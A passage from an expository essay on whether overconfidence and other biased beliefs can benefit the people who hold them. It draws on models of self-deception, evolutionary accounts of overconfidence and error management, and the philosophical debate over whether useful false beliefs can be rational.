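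Confidence must also make effort seem more worthwhile. It often does, but a student who only needs a pass may study less if she is sure of her ability. Job seekers also seem to try less when they are optimistic. Caballero and López-Pérez cite research by Spinnewijn in which more than 80% of American job seekers underestimated how long they would take to find work. They put little effort into searching and spent their savings too quickly.

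A person must also keep the false belief. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can make themselves forget bad news, but they know they tend to do so. Suppose good and bad news about the project are equally likely, and the chance of success is 70% after good news and 40% after bad. A student who always forgets bad news can't tell which kind she received, so she puts the chance at 55% and always starts. By her earlier judgement, always starting is worth 25 points on average, compared with 20 if she remembers everything and starts only after good news.

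The same habit hurts her if good news means a chance of only 55%. Because she knows she has the habit, she doubts good news even when it is real, estimates her chance at 47.5%, and never starts. With an accurate memory, she would have gained 12.5 points on average.

The student could get the same benefit without deceiving herself by setting a deadline with a penalty for missing it. The bias is worth having only if she cannot fix the weakness directly, as with the noisy learners who gained from unequal learning rates.

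### Competing for a prize

A bias can also help someone because of how other people act. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two rivals who each decide whether to claim a prize. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins the prize. Each claims the prize if she thinks she is stronger, but she can misjudge her rival's strength.

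Suppose a prize is worth 10 and each rival loses 4 by fighting, whoever wins. A person who would certainly lose a fight still gains on average by claiming the prize if her rival backs down more than 2 times in 7. A person who would win but stays away because she underrates herself gives up at least 6, so too much caution can lose more than too much boldness.

Johnson and Fowler find that if people misjudge their rivals by a fixed amount, overconfidence takes over the population when the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of fighting. If the misjudgements follow a bell curve, the threshold is about 0.7, and below it people evolve to be underconfident. The result depends on uncertainty about rivals, because if everyone could see who was stronger, the weaker side would always give way without a fight.

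Overconfidence can spread in this way even if it makes everyone worse off. Two equally strong rivals who both fight for the prize gain an average of 1 each, whereas they would have averaged 5 by tossing a coin for it. An overconfident general or trader may likewise gain an advantage over cautious rivals while adding to the whole group's losses.

Johnson and Fowler warn that overconfidence may now be harmful where fighting does more damage than it once did, relative to the value of the prize, as is perhaps true of war. In their model, the best amount of overconfidence also grows with uncertainty. They therefore expect it to be strongest in unfamiliar situations, such as conflicts with little-known enemies or markets for new financial products, where a mistake can be disastrous.

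They also show that, under certain assumptions, overconfident people behave as if they had calculated the expected gains and losses. Someone who actually did the calculation could be just as bold without overrating herself.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The same point applies to error management theory, a broader evolutionary argument that Haselton and Nettle (2006) develop in *The Paranoid Optimist*. The theory holds that natural selection favours a bias towards the less harmful of two mistakes. In one of their examples, an animal must decide whether something in the grass is a snake or a stick. Jumping away from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy, while failing to notice a snake may do 50 units of harm.

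Let z be the number of times worse it is to miss a real snake than to react to a stick, and let p be the probability of a snake. Reacting is best if pz is greater than 1 − p, which means

p > 1/(1 + z)

With z = 50, the threshold is about 2%, so a walker who correctly thinks the shape is 95% likely to be a stick should still jump. The same rule can justify boldness. If applying for a job takes an evening worth £20 and the job is worth £2,000, a person should apply whenever her chance is above 1%, even if she fully expects to be rejected.

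A person can run from a pop that was probably a cork without holding a false belief about it. In the same way, a walker can avoid what might be a snake while thinking it is probably a stick. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, criticise Haselton and Nettle for blurring this distinction between cautious action and false belief. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, the walker believes she has seen a snake, even though she would bet heavily that it is a stick.

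Someone who always acts on whatever she thinks is more likely would behave the same way if she overestimated the odds of a snake by a factor of 50. Asymmetric updating similarly distorts beliefs in the long run, multiplying the learner's estimated odds of a reward by the asymmetry ratio k. A learner whose k equals z therefore makes the best decisions even though her beliefs are wrong.

However, she has to use the same k for many decisions. A ratio of 3 is ideal when missing an opportunity is three times as bad as trying and failing, since she should then act on any chance above 25%. When failing is three times as bad, she should wait for a chance above 75%. But she already believes the chance is 75% when it is really 50%. An accurate learner can use the same estimate for both decisions and apply a different threshold to each.

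This matters for health, where one belief often affects several decisions. A man who is too optimistic about his heart may be more willing to take up exercise, but also to ignore chest pain.

Defenders of the theory can reply that a biased belief may be a less demanding mechanism than an accurate one with many thresholds. McKay and Efferson accept that this is possible, for example because accurate beliefs might demand too much of the brain. A listener who cannot judge exactly when an approaching object will arrive is safer expecting it too early than too late. But if she could judge the time accurately, she would do even better to judge it accurately and get ready early. McKay and Efferson say that the theory needs to explain what prevents accurate beliefs. The reply is plausible for a split-second reaction to a sound, but much less so for an investor or a surgeon who has time to work out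 the odds.

Cautious or bold behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a biased belief. For example, people cough when nothing threatens their lungs, but this doesn't show that they hold false beliefs about disease. The factory task is better evidence because both kinds of wrong answer lost players the same amount, so they had no reason to favour one answer to avoid a larger loss.

That result is somewhat hard to explain with error management theory, however. Haselton and Nettle expect people to be optimistic about what their own efforts can achieve and wary of outside dangers. They cite a finding that people think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers. Players in the factory task had no control over which factory they visited, yet they were slightly optimistic about it.

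### Which false beliefs could have evolved?

McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett set a stricter standard in *The evolution of misbelief* (2009). To count as a product of natural selection, a false belief must have helped people regularly, not just by luck. It must be a real belief, not just a policy of acting cautiously or boldly. The belief itself must also have helped, because a useful system can produce false beliefs that have no use of their own. Similarly, a smoke detector that reacts to burnt toast may be well designed, but the false alarm does no good.

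Of the candidates that McKay and Dennett consider, only positive illusions meet the standard. These are inflated views of one's own qualities, control over events and prospects. The evidence McKay and Dennett cite includes a study of men with AIDS in the late 1980s, in which those who realistically accepted that they would die typically died about nine months earlier than those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms and self-reported health.

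Men who were sicker in ways that these measures missed may still have been more ready to accept death. The finding also comes from a time when doctors had few effective treatments to offer, so a man lost little by denying his illness. Today, denial could lead a patient to refuse drugs that would keep him alive. Believing that treatment will work, unlike believing that it is unnecessary, may help a patient. Haselton and Nettle cite research in which unrealistic beliefs about controlling AIDS encouraged men with HIV to look after their health.

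Wilson and Lynn (2010) think that false beliefs are often adaptive but that the case for positive illusions is weak. Others doubt that there is convincing evidence for any adaptive false belief. McKay and Dennett maintain a position between the two in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), their reply to such critics.

### Useful beliefs and rational beliefs

Philosophers disagree about whether a false belief can be rational because it helps the person who holds it. Evidentialists hold that only evidence can make a belief rational. If someone offered the commuter £1,000 to believe that bus A always has a free seat, she would have a good reason to want that belief but no more reason than before to think it true. Pragmatists reply that the benefits of a belief can be reasons to hold it, at least in some cases.

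In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people do not know that their beliefs are biased. If the woman awaiting her bonus learned that she put the chance at 60% only because it was pleasant to do so, she would have grounds to return to 50%. She may be better off with the belief, but she cannot use that benefit to convince herself that the belief is true.

In 1877 the mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of passengers. It sinks. Clifford held that the owner was guilty of their deaths however sincerely he believed the ship was safe, and that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. A pragmatist need not defend the owner either. The owner's belief gave him peace of mind and saved him the cost of repairs, but it put the passengers' lives at risk, and their deaths count among its consequences.

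William James, the best-known critic of Clifford's view, allowed people to believe beyond the evidence when they have to make an important choice that evidence can't settle. His exception doesn't cover most of the tasks in which researchers have studied asymmetric updating, because evidence can settle the questions involved, as the commuter can by counting seats.

James also pointed out that holding some beliefs helps make them true. Suppose confidence raises a climber's chance of making a difficult jump from 40% to 60%. If she believes the chance is 60%, she is right, and an evidentialist has little to object to. Only a belief above 60% would go beyond the evidence. Bénabou and Tirole's student, by contrast, has a project with a 40% chance of success if she works on it, whatever she believes. Believing the chance is 60% is useful because it gets her to work, but the belief is still false.

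The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti takes a position between the two sides. She accepts that such beliefs are irrational but argues that some are "epistemically innocent", meaning that they bring a significant benefit in knowledge or understanding that the person could not easily have gained without them. For instance, overrating their abilities might keep someone working towards a goal and so give them experience they would otherwise have missed.

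When people see only the outcomes of the options they choose, optimism can help them learn, because an optimist keeps trying a good option after a few bad outcomes. But a strong optimist gives little weight to the bad news she collects. She could also get the same evidence by using an exploration bonus, which adds value to options she knows little about. The false belief is therefore excusable only if she has no such alternative. With Huntington's disease, optimism has the opposite effect, because people who assume they are healthy may avoid the one test that could tell them whether they are right.
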